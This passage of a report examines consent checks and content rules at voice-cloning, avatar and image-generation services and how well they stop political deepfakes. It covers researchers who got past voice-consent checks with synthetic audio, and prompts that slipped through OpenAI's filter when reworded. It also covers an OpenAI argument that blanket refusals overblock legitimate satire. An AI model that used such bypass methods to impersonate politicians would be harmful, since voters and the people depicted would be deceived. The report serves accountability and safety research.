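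Veed rejected that argument a few weeks later. Reporters for Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* had got past the same check, and Veed's co-founder Sabba Keynejad told them this was "an unrealistic use case", saying that anybody who already had an unauthorised clone had no reason to make it again elsewhere. He has a point about audio, but Veed is also a video service, and somebody might want the voice there to use with its other features. Veed also said it had recently begun to block the voices of well-known politicians and celebrities automatically, but did not say whose. The Center's figures do not show whether the block was in place when its researchers ran their tests.

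### One employee's voice

Consumer Reports asked whether a customer could clone an ordinary person's voice from public audio. Justin Brookman, its director of technology policy, described the study to a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025). The researchers picked Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify because all six were free or cheap and their safeguards differed. The sample therefore cannot show what share of the industry lacks safeguards.

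ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required a researcher to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, confirming the legal right to clone the voice. Consumer Reports judged that these four had no meaningful barrier because none used technical means to establish the speaker's consent or to restrict customers to cloning their own voices. All four easily produced a clone of the employee's voice.

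Descript required a recorded consent statement. Brookman told the senators that Resemble AI also required a specific phrase, while IT Brew (2025) reported that it required live audio, which the investigators replaced with a recording. The resulting clone was not "compelling". This probably explains why NBC Miami reported that five of the six services had easily bypassed safeguards, while Consumer Reports counted four that failed to take basic steps. Resemble AI told NBC that it had "robust safeguards" against impersonation.

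The researchers also recorded how much each company learned about its customer. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required a name, an email address or both. ElevenLabs and Resemble AI charged $5 and $1 respectively for a custom clone, so they would normally have had payment details too. Although Descript had one of the better consent checks, its identity check was among the weaker ones. If somebody got a fake consent statement past Descript, the company might have had only an email address to trace.

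Consumer Reports did not test politicians' voices. Its result for ElevenLabs is compatible with the Center's, because a blocklist of public figures does not protect a private employee. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the researchers acknowledged their small sample and their reliance on what companies told them, and that some companies did not respond.

In Proof News' June 2024 test of ElevenLabs, reporters used the $5 plan, where they ticked a box. A company spokesperson said that its consent check, Voice CAPTCHA, applied to the professional version of the service. Consumer Reports found the same box nine months later, so at both dates the quick clones that the company now calls "instant" depended on the customer's word.

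### The services in 2026

The findings apply only to the products tested, as they were at the time. Both tests of PlayHT took place before Meta bought PlayAI, the company behind it, in July 2025.

In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, where the Biden robocall went out, wrote to Lovo, Speechify, Veed and ElevenLabs. She asked each company how it verifies consent and how many violations it catches before and after a clone is made, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026). In the letter to ElevenLabs, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she also asked how many attempts to clone a blocked voice it had detected, how many had succeeded, and what percentage it stopped in real time. Answers would fill most of the gaps in the company's enforcement record, but ElevenLabs' reply, as quoted by Axios, contains no figures.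 The other three companies did not immediately respond.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tested Speechify again and in July asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate the company (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). Its testers found that Speechify Studio, the company's voiceover product, now asks customers to read a script aloud, a step Consumer Reports had not found 16 months earlier. However, according to the group's *Draft Complaint* (2026), the software accepted speech that did not match the script, and customers could skip the reading by uploading a file. The next step was a single checkbox. The testers cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the New Hampshire message.

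The testers also objected to a voice that Speechify itself supplied. The company's blog had advertised a "Barack Obama voice simulator", which appeared in the product as "Mr. President", and the testers found no sign that Obama had licensed it. Yet Speechify required customers cloning a voice to confirm that it did not belong to a celebrity or political figure.

These are allegations by an advocacy group working with law students, not findings by a regulator. The group goes too far in claiming that Speechify's sign-up leaves no trail to a real person. By the group's own account, the free version of Speechify Studio does not include cloning, and the cheapest plan that does costs $19 a month. A payment usually leaves some trail, even if it leads to a middleman. The test of the script is more damaging, though Speechify could answer it by showing that its software now checks the words.

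Consumer Reports' findings on Descript and Resemble AI date from March 2025, and both companies may have changed their checks since then.

### What each consent check establishes

Self-attestation only records a customer's promise that they have permission to clone a voice, so it doesn't stop anyone willing to lie. It still lets the company close the account of someone who lied, and it may prompt a customer who had never thought about permission to consider it. In 2024, Lovo's form also had space for the voice owner's contact details, which would have let the company ask the owner directly, but customers could leave it blank.

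**Live recording** is a little stronger because the customer has to speak into a microphone and can't simply upload a politician's speech. But someone could still play the speech into the microphone through a loudspeaker. The requirement mostly degrades the sample, as with Resemble AI's unconvincing clone. A poor sample can seriously impair a model. In its developers' tests, Alania-2, a Turkish speech system, skipped between 29% and 49% of the words when background noise was 12 decibels below the speech. This protection depends on weaknesses that developers work hard to remove.

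**A spoken consent statement** requires the customer to supply particular words, which software confirms by transcribing the recording. A governor's recorded speeches are unlikely to include a sentence agreeing to a voice clone, so this check blocks public recordings much more reliably than a live microphone does. It establishes that the right words exist in an acceptable voice, but both the Center and Proof News showed that the voice may be synthetic. If a service does not check the words, as the Consumer Federation of America alleges of Speechify, in practice it requires only a live recording.

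A more demanding version combines **a fresh script with speaker recognition**, as Voice CAPTCHA does. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed public account in *Alania-2*. Their company, PatientDesk AI, sells the system commercially. To make a professional clone, the speaker reads aloud a random Turkish sentence drawn from about three million combinations. The sentence expires after 15 minutes. Speech recognition must confirm the sentence, and the speaker embedding of the reading must then have a cosine similarity of at least 0.45 to that of the uploaded recordings.

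The developers tested that threshold on 13 consenting speakers. It accepted 0.45% of 2,460 pairs of recordings by different people, or about 11 pairs, and they reported that it rejected 0.5% of genuine readings. The second figure is less reliable because they had only 84 pairs of recordings by the same person. A single rejection would have been 1.2%, so 0.5% must be an estimate. Thirteen people also make only 78 possible pairings of different speakers, so one pair of similar voices could account for most of the false matches. The test shows that the method works on a small group, but not how well it would work with thousands of customers or against a professional impressionist.

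A fresh script establishes that someone produced the requested sentence within a short time, in a voice like the one on the recordings, but not that a human spoke it. Saygili and colleagues closed the most obvious gap by making their own service refuse to synthesise any sentence currently in use as a challenge, but they cannot control other services. Hassan's letter cites a September 2025 study by the security firm NCC Group, which found that people with limited money and technical skill could obtain real-time voice cloning. As these tools spread, a short deadline protects less, and the check increasingly needs a detector for synthetic speech as well.

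The developers openly acknowledge that they require the live reading only for professional clones, because these reproduce a voice more closely. Professional clones scored about 0.77 for similarity to the real speaker, against about 0.65 for instant clones. For instant clones, the company relies on the user's statement alone. It does not yet watermark its audio, and it has no policy on the voices of public figures beyond requiring consent. ElevenLabs made the same distinction between the two kinds of clone in 2024. The distinction is hard to defend for political figures, because a fake can be good enough without being the best possible clone. The 14 convincing European fakes from ElevenLabs needed only two minutes of speech each.

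**Vetting the customer** means that people, rather than software, decide whether to allow a clone. In 2024 Respeecher, which sells to film and game studios, asked applicants whose voice they wanted and why, and required a signed agreement with explicit permission. It told customers that a clone involved extra security checks and might be expensive. This process produces a named customer, a stated purpose and a document that somebody can be held to. Consumer Reports recommended that companies consider supervised cloning of this kind, with a contract settling who is liable for misuse.

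The large cloud companies went in the same direction. Microsoft and OpenAI were still holding back a wide release of their cloning tools in March 2025 for fear of misuse, Biometric Update reported. Microsoft's Azure cloud service offered custom voices only to approved customers and required a recorded statement from the speaker. That year, Google Cloud also required approval and a consent recording for its "instant custom voice". OpenAI has since asked for a consent recording from the selected customers to whom it offers custom voices. Combining approval with a recording makes sense because the company learns who the customer is through approval and gets evidence about the speaker from the recording.

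Even after vetting a customer, companies largely rely on trust for how the voice is later used. Cloud companies often sell to businesses that build products for their own customers, so the person typing the words may be someone the cloud company has never vetted. Signatures can also be false. In a campaign, an aide may well sign for the candidate, and a reviewer would have trouble knowing whether the aide had the authority.

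No consent check can establish that a speaker approves of everything a clone will later be made to say. A candidate who agrees to a clone for Spanish-language advertisements has not agreed to every sentence a staff member might type a month later. A company that wants consent to cover the message as well as the voice needs some control over the script or a way for the speaker to withdraw permission.

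### Whether consent makes a blocklist unnecessary

A service that could reliably confirm every speaker's consent would seem not to need a list of blocked politicians. Nobody could clone the president's voice without the president's consent, and the same rule would protect a mayor whom no company would think to list. Senators could clone their own voices without asking for an exception.

A rough calculation supports this argument. A consent check compares the customer with one voice, so at the rate measured for Alania-2 a stranger has about a 0.45% chance of passing. If a company used the same software and threshold to compare customers with a blocklist of politicians, and the comparisons were independent, a list of 100 politicians would stop about 36% of innocent customers and a list of 1,000 would stop about 99%. The company could make the list usable only by requiring a much closer match,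 and it would then miss more recordings of the politicians themselves.

In the Center's 240 attempts, ElevenLabs' blocklist was the only safeguard that stopped a clip outright. It stopped all 25 attempts to clone the five politicians it covered. The required statements at Descript, Invideo AI and Veed stopped no attempts. These results don't show that blocklists work better than consent checks in general, because the Center did not test a check that matched a fresh script to the speaker. Reporters had also got around ElevenLabs' block on Biden earlier that year.

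A better reason to keep a blocklist is that it and the consent check have different weaknesses, so a fake that defeats one does not automatically defeat the other. Suppose a customer uploads a senator's speech and answers the consent check with synthetic audio. A better imitation is more likely to pass the check, but the upload is a genuine recording of a listed voice, which is the easiest case for a blocklist. A customer who uploads a sample too unlike the senator to trigger the list will probably get a clone that is also less like the senator. This second point is weaker, since software and human listeners do not always agree on which voices sound alike.

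Consent checks are also most likely to fail for politicians. Faking a statement requires a synthetic version of the speaker's voice, and recordings of politicians are plentiful. Some companies have even sold ready-made imitations, as Speechify allegedly did with Obama.

OpenAI reached much the same conclusion when it previewed its cloning model, Voice Engine, in March 2024. It argued that any broad release of such technology should include a check that speakers are knowingly adding their voices and a "no-go" list of prominent figures. Brookman made the same two recommendations to senators a year later on behalf of Consumer Reports.

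With a strong consent check, the list could be much shorter than the "hundreds" of names ElevenLabs reported in 2024. It would need to cover only people whose voices are so widely available that someone could realistically fake their consent statement. Candidates for a county commission would rely on the consent check, so it would have to apply to every clone. Where services still accept a ticked box for instant clones, requiring the live check instead would probably protect more candidates than adding names to a list. It would also make instant cloning slower, and speed is much of what customers pay for. In the one live test that Saygili and colleagues describe, their software rejected the wrong speaker in less than three seconds, and they plan to bring live verification to instant clones.

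## Synthesia and HeyGen: consent for talking avatars

Synthesia, a London company, and its competitor HeyGen sell talking avatars, digital presenters that read out a customer's script. The customer also picks the presenter's face, language and tone, according to The Star's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025). This gives the customer much less freedom than a generator that turns any written request into a video. Typing a president's name into the script only makes the presenter say the name. To make a politician speak, the customer needs an avatar of that politician, so the companies can apply their strictest check to avatar creation.

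Customers who don't want to show their own face use a stock avatar. The company makes one by filming a paid actor in front of a green screen for about half a day, then offers it to all its customers. A custom avatar reproduces a particular person, usually the customer or a colleague. HeyGen's *Avatar V* (2026) describes a model that copies someone, including their talking rhythm and habitual gestures, from a short reference video without retraining for each person.

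*HeyGen Voice* (Andreev, Gusev, Narayan et al., October 2026) describes HeyGen's matching speech model. It can clone a voice from a minute of speech or less, recorded on any device, and it adapts the delivery and acoustics to the setting shown in the picture. In a blind test, users who cloned their own voices preferred it to ElevenLabs' latest model in 62% of votes.

### Matching the face to the person

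HeyGen describes its consent procedure in its *Biometric Information Privacy Notice* (2024), last updated in May 2026. The company asks for permission before it collects any biometric data. The customer uploads footage, and the person in it makes a separate verification recording. Software measures the geometry of the face in both and checks that the two match. HeyGen then deletes these measurements, typically within minutes.

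A customer who uploads a governor's speech should therefore fail the check unless the governor also makes the verification recording. Like ElevenLabs' Voice CAPTCHA, the check protects mayors as well as presidents. But HeyGen gives no error rates for the match and doesn't describe in the notice how it would spot a synthetic verification recording. Synthetic speech got past the spoken consent checks at several voice-cloning services.

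It is less clear how far the check extends. Andreev and colleagues write that HeyGen requires verified consent from anyone whose voice a customer clones, but HeyGen's *Content Moderation Policy* (2024) acknowledges that the automated checks differ between features and don't guarantee that customers have permission for every voice they use. The policy also lists avatars made from photographs separately from custom avatars, and its paragraph on obtaining explicit consent covers only custom avatars. A general ban on depicting real people without their consent applies to both. So it is unclear whether a customer who animates a politician's photograph has to pass the face match or only has to follow the general ban.

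According to Fortune (2024), Synthesia's chief executive, Victor Riparbelli, said that the company requires users to verify their identity and give consent, and that it was "impossible" to clone someone there from a YouTube video. Garfinkle (2025), in *AI avatars are here in full force*, described making her own Synthesia avatar as "a choreographed experience" that she went through alone. Recordings of a politician's old speeches would not include that choreographed performance.

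People shown in HeyGen avatars can write to the company's moderators at any time to ask for removal, and can withdraw consent to the use of their biometric data. For people in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, HeyGen destroys the face data within 60 days after a customer deletes the avatar. The maximum is longer in Illinois, at three years after the person's last use of the service, and in Texas, at one year after the data has served its purpose. These measures don't remove videos that the customer has already published. HeyGen makes the customer responsible for taking those down, so a candidate who falls out with a campaign consultant may depend on the consultant to remove them.

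### Stock presenters in propaganda

Three propaganda campaigns in late 2022 and early 2023 used Synthesia avatars of actors whom the company had filmed and paid. The actors had consented to the avatars, so checking for the consent of the person shown would not have flagged the videos.

Graphika, a company that studies online influence campaigns, found two of the videos while tracking Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network. *Deepfake It Till You Make It* describes newsreaders presenting under the logo of Wolf News, a probably fictitious channel. One video accused the American government of "hypocritical repetition of empty rhetoric" on gun violence, and the other called for cooperation between China and the United States. Graphika's analysts first took the newsreaders for hired actors. They then used a reverse image search and found the same faces in unrelated marketing videos, including one in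 which the man introduced himself as an avatar. Synthesia offered both presenters on its website, as "Anna" and "Jason", for as little as $30 a month. It also promised there to screen all content and said that political content was "not tolerated or approved". None of the network's videos that Graphika identified had more than 300 views.

In January 2023, videos spread on WhatsApp in which avatars with American accents urged the people of Burkina Faso to support the military government of Ibrahim Traoré, who had seized power in a coup the previous September. One introduced herself as Alisha, a "Pan-Africanist". Vice's *Someone Made AI Videos of 'Americans' Backing a Military Coup* (2023) confirmed that the avatars came from Synthesia. One of them had also presented a video on Synthesia's YouTube channel that told viewers human moderators made it "impossible to spread misinformation" with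 its product.

The Venezuelan campaign reached many more people. A YouTube channel called House of News Español showed an avatar named Noah asking whether the country was as badly off as the media claimed. That video had 270,000 views, and another, about an opposition leader's alleged spending, had more than 100,000, Vice reported. Presenters on state television played the clips from Twitter posts, so Venezuelans saw what looked like praise from the foreign press. The encyclopedia article *Synthesia (company)* cites a 2023 report by Freedom House, an American nonprofit, as finding that governments, including Venezuela's, had used the company's tools for fake news broadcasts. But the government's authorship of these clips is not well documented. The head of the Venezuelan fact-checking group that first drew attention to them said he could not directly attribute them to the government.

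View counts don't show how many people believed the videos. The scripts contained awkward English, and a media scholar told Vice she would be surprised if anyone fell for the Burkina Faso clips. But Venezuelans reading Spanish subtitles were less likely to notice the mistakes.

In all three cases, outsiders provided the public evidence. Synthesia then traced the videos and banned the customers, though it refused to name the one behind the Burkina Faso clips. When Vice asked about the Venezuela videos, the company would not at first confirm that they had broken its rules. Shortly after the article appeared, it announced that it had banned the user and was urgently reviewing its moderation. The Irish Times (2023) reported that YouTube suspended five accounts, including House of News.

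### Why moderators let the scripts through

Riparbelli told Vice that the Burkina Faso scripts contained no explicit language and required "deep contextual understanding". When he was shown one of the Wolf News videos, he said it was "very difficult to ascertain that this is misinformation", according to Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023).

He had a point. An appeal to support a government is an opinion, and so is a complaint about American gun policy. The deception was mostly in the presentation, which showed viewers an American pan-Africanist who did not exist or a fake news channel. A moderator who checked the Burkina Faso script only for false facts would have found very little. But Synthesia's rules at the time banned all political content, and an avatar calling for solidarity with a junta is plainly political. Missing that was a failure of enforcement,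 however hard it may be to judge whether such content is true.

Alexandru Voica, Synthesia's head of corporate affairs, told AFP in a 2025 report carried by The Star that a few videos had slipped through, partly because of an enforcement gap for "factually accurate but polarising type content", exaggerated claims and propaganda. He said the company had since introduced new procedures.

### Two sets of rules for politics

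In October 2024, *Introducing new guidelines for political content on Synthesia* (Voica, 2024) announced that only enterprise customers with a custom avatar could make political videos. Synthesia confirms the identity of each enterprise customer, whether a person or an organisation. Because anonymous $30 customers may not make political videos, moderators no longer have to decide whether their opinions are propaganda. HeyGen bans political content for everyone.

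The table lists the main rules. Synthesia's rules come from its *Acceptable Use Policy* and two help pages, *Disagreeable Content* (by Diaz-Gomes) and *Platform Integrity*.

| | HeyGen | Synthesia |
|---|---|---|
| Avatar of a real person | Only with that person's explicit consent | Only with that person's consent |
| Public figures | Explicit consent for the face. For the voice, permission plus HeyGen's written approval | No impersonation, but allows respectful satire with a custom avatar |
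| Political opinion and campaigning | Banned | Enterprise customers with a custom avatar |
| News-style videos | No separate rule, but bans political matters and false claims about events such as elections | Enterprise customers with a custom avatar. Bans fake news |
| Stock avatars in politics | Banned | Neutral accounts of past events. Campaigns and commentary need Synthesia's written consent |

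HeyGen's rule is easier to apply but broad, since it bans any "content related to political matters". HeyGen has an approval process for candidates' voices, but under its policy, permission does not make prohibited political content acceptable. A senator could get approval to clone their own voice and still break the rules by using it to explain a bill.

Synthesia lets a campaign with an enterprise account use an avatar of its own candidate if the candidate consents. It also allows parody of famous people with a custom avatar, but the person shown in the avatar must consent, so a satirist would probably need an actor to play the famous person.

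Synthesia's documents also conflict on impersonation. The Acceptable Use Policy prohibits impersonation that is likely to mislead, but only in videos made on non-enterprise plans. The help page bans impersonating any private or public individual with any avatar, and doesn't exempt enterprise plans. The policy's exemption is odd because enterprise customers are the ones Synthesia allows to make political videos. An enterprise customer who made a fake video of an opponent would still be breaking the rules, though, because the policy's bans on disinformation and on violating a person's publicity rights apply to every plan.

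### Checking the words

A campaign's press officer could make an avatar of herself and pass every consent check. A colleague could then type a script in which she falsely tells voters that their polling place has moved. Both companies prohibit such a video, but the consent checks wouldn't catch it because she agreed to the use of her face. Only a review of the script could stop it, and the reviewer would have to know or look up where people in that town vote.

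Synthesia reviews videos during production, before the customer receives the file. This timing makes sense because Synthesia has little control over a video once the customer has downloaded it. The 2024 guidelines subject all political content to review. Synthesia's help index, *Ensure Trust & Safety*, also lists a tool that comments on a script before generation, an appeals procedure and guidance on final warnings.

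HeyGen's accounts of how it reviews content differ. *Avatar V* describes a two-stage process in which software screens, and human moderators review, everything customers upload or generate. Under its policy, however, HeyGen only "may" use automated tools, and people "may" also review any content. A HeyGen help page describes an automatic review of pending videos, after which customers whose videos are rejected can explain their purpose and request a manual review. This suggests that people review only some videos.

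The same help page advises paying customers to create their own avatar to make rejection less likely. There are good reasons to treat custom avatars more leniently, since a stock actor has not agreed to represent every customer's views. But if moderators scrutinise custom avatars less, the press officer's script with the false polling place is more likely to get through than if a stock presenter read it.

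### The actors

Connor Yeates, a British actor and model, was sleeping on a friend's sofa when he signed a three-year contract with Synthesia for €4,600. He later discovered that his image had been used to promote Traoré. Dan Dewhirst, who signed with the company in 2021, found his likeness in the Venezuelan videos, according to the encyclopedia article. Both had agreed to become avatars, but neither wrote or approved the scripts.

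An actor's options afterwards depend largely on the contract. Simon Lee, a South Korean actor who had licensed his image to an AI marketing company, told AFP that his contract prevented him from removing videos in which his avatar posed as a doctor and sold questionable cures. Adam Coy, an actor in New York, received $1,000 for a year's use of his face and voice. His contract with another company, MCM, excluded only pornography, alcohol and tobacco, so it allowed videos in which his avatar claimed to come from the future and predicted disasters. A politician who makes a custom avatar may have more bargaining power, but would run the same risk by signing a broad permission in a hurry.

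Synthesia now bars customers from using a stock avatar in a way that suggests the real actor holds a political view. This rule also has an exception for enterprise plans, although the help page bans any statement of opinion by a stock avatar. Synthesia announced that it has also set up a $1 million pool of company shares for actors, with options for those whose avatars have been popular or have appeared in its marketing. The pool doesn't compensate actors for the use of their faces in propaganda.

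### Missing numbers

Neither company's policies give the number of scripts it has refused, customers it has banned or people who have asked for removal. HeyGen's technical papers don't give these figures either. Andreev and colleagues collected 42,875 listener ratings to compare the quality of speech models, but their section on ethics contains no test of the consent check or the moderation. The section does report that HeyGen's system includes AudioSeal, an audio watermark that could help investigators trace a clip. Without enforcement figures, outsiders cannot tell how strictly HeyGen enforces its broad ban on politics.

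Independent testing is also scarce. AFP's journalist got an avatar to say "outrageous things", but the agency did not name the platform. In October 2024, Synthesia announced that it would let outsiders test its moderation later that month, in an exercise organised by the American standards agency NIST and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. The announcement came before the exercise, so it contains no results.

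## OpenAI: politicians in ChatGPT images and in Sora videos

OpenAI's image and video models can depict a politician from a typed name, whereas Synthesia and HeyGen build a custom avatar from footage of one person. OpenAI's rules on depicting politicians have varied by product and year. DALL·E, its earlier image generator, refused to depict any public figure. Since March 2025, ChatGPT has drawn adult public figures unless they opt out. Sora refused to depict living public figures unless they opted in.

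### The 2024 election rules

DALL·E's block on generating likenesses at first covered only "prominent political figures", according to *New DALL-E content sharing policy*, a notice to users. OpenAI then extended it to all public figures and began rejecting uploaded photographs with realistic faces. With both safeguards in place, it let users post generated photorealistic faces on social media. One user asked whether the rule covered dead figures such as Napoleon and Elvis, an issue over which OpenAI later had considerable trouble with Sora.

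In January 2024, OpenAI (2024) published its plans for that year's elections. DALL·E would decline requests for images of real people, including candidates. OpenAI also barred developers from building chatbots that pretended to be candidates. It barred applications for campaigning or lobbying too, because it was still studying how well its tools could persuade people.

OpenAI enforced the chatbot rule within days. We Deserve Better, a political action committee supporting Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination, had hired a start-up called Delphi to build Dean.Bot, which answered voters' questions as though it were Phillips. On 20 January, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had suspended Delphi's account for breaking its rules on campaigning and on impersonating people without consent. The bot carried a disclaimer that it was an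 AI tool, and Phillips's supporters had paid for it, so it was far less deceptive than the Biden robocall that went out in the same primary a day later. But OpenAI could enforce a flat ban on campaigning without judging whether any voter would be fooled.

OpenAI was even more cautious with voices. In March 2024 it previewed Voice Engine, which could clone a voice from a 15-second recording, but decided against a general release, citing the election year among its reasons. It allowed a few partners, including HeyGen, to use the model if they obtained the speaker's explicit consent, told listeners that the voices were AI-generated, and did not let their own users create voices. These restrictions kept the tool away from people like Kramer's magician but did little to reduce the supply of voice clones, since ElevenLabs and others were already selling them.

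After the November election, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests for DALL·E images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, J.D. Vance, Tim Walz and Joe Biden in the month before Election Day, or more than 8,000 a day. That figure is more informative than anything ElevenLabs has published about its blocklist, but OpenAI did not say how many such requests got through, so the share it blocked is unknown. The figure counts requests instead of people, so a customer who reworded one request ten times could account for ten refusals. It also doesn't separate harmless requests, such as a joke birthday card, from deceptive ones, such as a fake arrest, and it covers only five of the most famous politicians in the country.

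OpenAI supported legislation that was narrower than its own rule for DALL·E. In May 2024 it endorsed a Senate bill to ban deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates in political advertising, with exceptions for speech that the First Amendment protects. The bill would have allowed an obvious caricature of Trump, which DALL·E would have refused to draw.

### Blocking a request or removing the name

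In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Princeton researchers Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) measured the refusals from outside the company. They collected articles from 31 high- and low-quality news sites and chose 25 headlines for each of eight politicians: Trump, Vance, Harris, Biden and four Democrats who were potential running mates for Harris. When a politician had too few headlines, they put that person's name into a headline about their party's presidential candidate.

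A language model turned each headline into a request for a photograph of the scene, then reworded the request, producing 400 prompts. Every week from early August to the end of November 2024, the researchers sent all 400 to OpenAI's DALL·E 3, Stability AI's Stable Image Core and StarryAI, a smaller service aimed at artists.

| Service | Politicians' names in the prompt | Requests blocked, out of 7,200 | When it blocked one wording, how often it blocked the other |
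|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removed before generation | 1,227 (17.0%) | 25% |
| Stability AI | Left in | 1,063 (14.8%) | 96% |
| StarryAI | Left in | 0 | No blocks |

OpenAI's 17% makes its safeguards look weaker than they were, because its system rewrote every prompt it accepted before passing it to the image model. For example, it changed a request for Tim Walz campaigning to one for "a Caucasian male politician" campaigning. All the original prompts named a politician, but only 1% still did after rewriting, and most of those kept "Vance" as the first name of an unidentified man. Greene and colleagues analysed the text of the prompts, not the faces in the pictures, but a generator is unlikely to produce a recognisable Walz from that description.

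Removing the name was much more dependable than blocking the request. OpenAI's filter often blocked a request in one wording and accepted it in another, so a customer could have got past it by rephrasing. The only prompt it blocked in every week of the study showed Harris staging a coup against Biden, which was based on a Newsmax headline. The rewriting step didn't depend on recognising a harmful scene, so it protected politicians even when the filter accepted the request.

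Stability AI's blocking changed so quickly that a test of it could go out of date within a week or two. It blocked almost nothing until late October, when its block rate jumped to about 64% without any clear change in its written policy. It then blocked 96% of prompts about people on the presidential tickets and 31.5% of those about other politicians. The blocking stopped two weeks after the election.

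The study can't supply the success rate missing from OpenAI's figure of 250,000 refusals. Those refusals happened in ChatGPT, whereas the researchers sent their requests through OpenAI's interface for developers. They also started from news headlines, which include many harmless scenes that a company might reasonably allow. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, supported the project, but the results are unflattering to OpenAI's filter, and the researchers describe their method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

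### From a ban to an opt-out

OpenAI dropped the blanket refusal on 25 March 2025, when it built image generation directly into GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new generator could often draw a public figure from a name alone. OpenAI announced in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that it would not block images of adult public figures, but would apply the same limits as for uploaded photographs of people. These covered erotic and hateful imagery, some kinds of violence, and other material its policies prohibited. Public figures could opt out of being drawn. OpenAI said the change could help educational, historical, satirical and political speech. The programmer Simon Willison immediately noticed that the policy was much more permissive than the rule for DALL·E.

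Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the change that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She favoured an opt-out mainly because she did not want OpenAI's staff to decide who was "important enough" to count as a public figure, as blocking public figures would require. An opt-out list lets anyone the models can depict decide for themselves whether to be blocked.

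She also thought companies tend to overestimate how safe it is to refuse requests. The harm from a fake image is easy to picture, but nobody notices the jokes, lessons and useful pictures that are lost when the tool refuses. In her view, companies should not have to justify small everyday benefits against a hypothetical worst case. She expected some people to see the change as a lowering of safety standards, but argued that better technical controls had made the old bans unnecessary.

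OpenAI's own tests partly support this argument. On prompts from testers who were trying to break the rules, adding refusals by the chat model to the other filters raised the share of results without a violating image from 95.5% to 97.1%, but cut the share of permissible requests that the system accepted from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, the system accepted more than 99% of permissible requests with or without the extra layer. This suggests that the permissible requests it blocks are mainly those close to breaking the rules, as political satire often is. But OpenAI gave no separate result for public figures, so the tests don't show how much satire the DALL·E rule had suppressed.

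Critics first objected to how the opt-out worked. A writer at BGR, a technology site, asked where the list was and why OpenAI had not announced it before releasing the generator. People could already make pictures of politicians who had never heard of the list. Two weeks after the release, a commentator for UTS (2025), the University of Technology Sydney, wrote that Australia's politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. By July, OpenAI's user guidance linked to a form for public figures.

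A president has staff who can find and fill in a form. A candidate for a county commission probably doesn't, and can't easily find out whether the model has learned their face. At first, the model may be unable to draw the candidate because too few labelled photographs exist. If the campaign attracts press coverage, a later version may be able to, and nobody is responsible for telling the candidate.

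The writer at BGR also argued that satire was a poor excuse for photorealism, since cartoonists had never needed ChatGPT to mock a politician and readers could tell that a cartoon was a joke. This is a strong argument against realistic images presented without context, but a weaker one for the old rule, which barred cartoons as well as fake photographs.

OpenAI allowed images of public figures partly to make room for satire, but Jang's opt-out proposal would let politicians block satire of themselves. Those who dislike mockery have the most reason to opt out, and if OpenAI fully honours their requests, their critics can't make harmless caricatures of them or fake images of their arrest. Politicians who don't opt out can still be the subject of both. Because an opt-out list doesn't distinguish satire from deception, OpenAI still needs rules about what an image shows and how people will understand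 it.

### The current image rules

OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) barred customers from editing a picture of any real person without that person's explicit consent. Customers could create a picture of a public figure from a text prompt, provided they did not use it to impersonate, harass, defraud or mislead. A customer who altered a news photograph to put a governor in a prison cell without the governor's consent therefore broke the rules. A customer who described the same scene in a text prompt did not, unless the picture broke a rule on harassment or deception, even though the two pictures might look almost identical. The distinction protects private citizens much better than politicians, because the model can produce a politician's likeness without being given a photograph.

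OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, more broadly prohibit customers from using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or a voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". An obvious cartoon of a president does not break this rule, even without consent. An unauthorised realistic picture of the president taking a bribe does, even if the customer meant it as a joke, because a viewer could mistake it for a photograph. The rule is similar to the one against deception that OpenAI endorsed for legislation in 2024.

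The policies also prohibit impersonation, political campaigning, election interference and attempts to discourage voting. Read literally, they let a private citizen make a cartoon mocking a senator but stop the senator's campaign from making a flattering portrait for a leaflet. Customers who break the rules may lose access and can appeal, and OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners. The policies don't mention the opt-out form, though OpenAI may still honour it.

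For images, OpenAI checks the request, the material going into the model and the finished picture. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports that, in tests, the generator produced 685 violating pictures from 3,112 hostile prompts. The check on requests alone would have caught 77% of those pictures, and the check on finished pictures 87%. Together they caught 96%, because some violations were apparent only from the request and others only from the picture.

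OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, reports results for political content separately. The Sunburst version showed users a violating image for 0.35% of hostile political prompts, the Flare version for 0.71%, and Images 2.0 for 1.06%. These percentages correspond to one, two and three images out of 282 prompts, too few to show an improvement, and OpenAI says none of the differences in violating images shown was statistically significant. The generator produced a harmless picture for about nine in ten of these prompts, so the filters had little to block.

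Even this figure probably leaves out some of the fakes that matter most to a politician, because OpenAI put "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a separate category, "Other", along with religious satire and attempts to trick the system. Sunburst showed violating images for 1.64% of the prompts in that category. An automated grader made all these judgments by applying OpenAI's own policy, so an image that the policy permits counts as safe even if a voter would take it for a photograph. Such differences may help explain why NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported an 80% failure rate for the new generator on false claims about midterm candidates.

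Small failure rates matter more for a service this large. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). If one request in 100,000 were a deliberate attempt at a political fake, there would be about 30,000 attempts a week, and a failure rate of 0.35% would let through about 100. The one-in-100,000 share is hypothetical, and OpenAI hasn't published its actual figure.

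### Sora's opt-in rule

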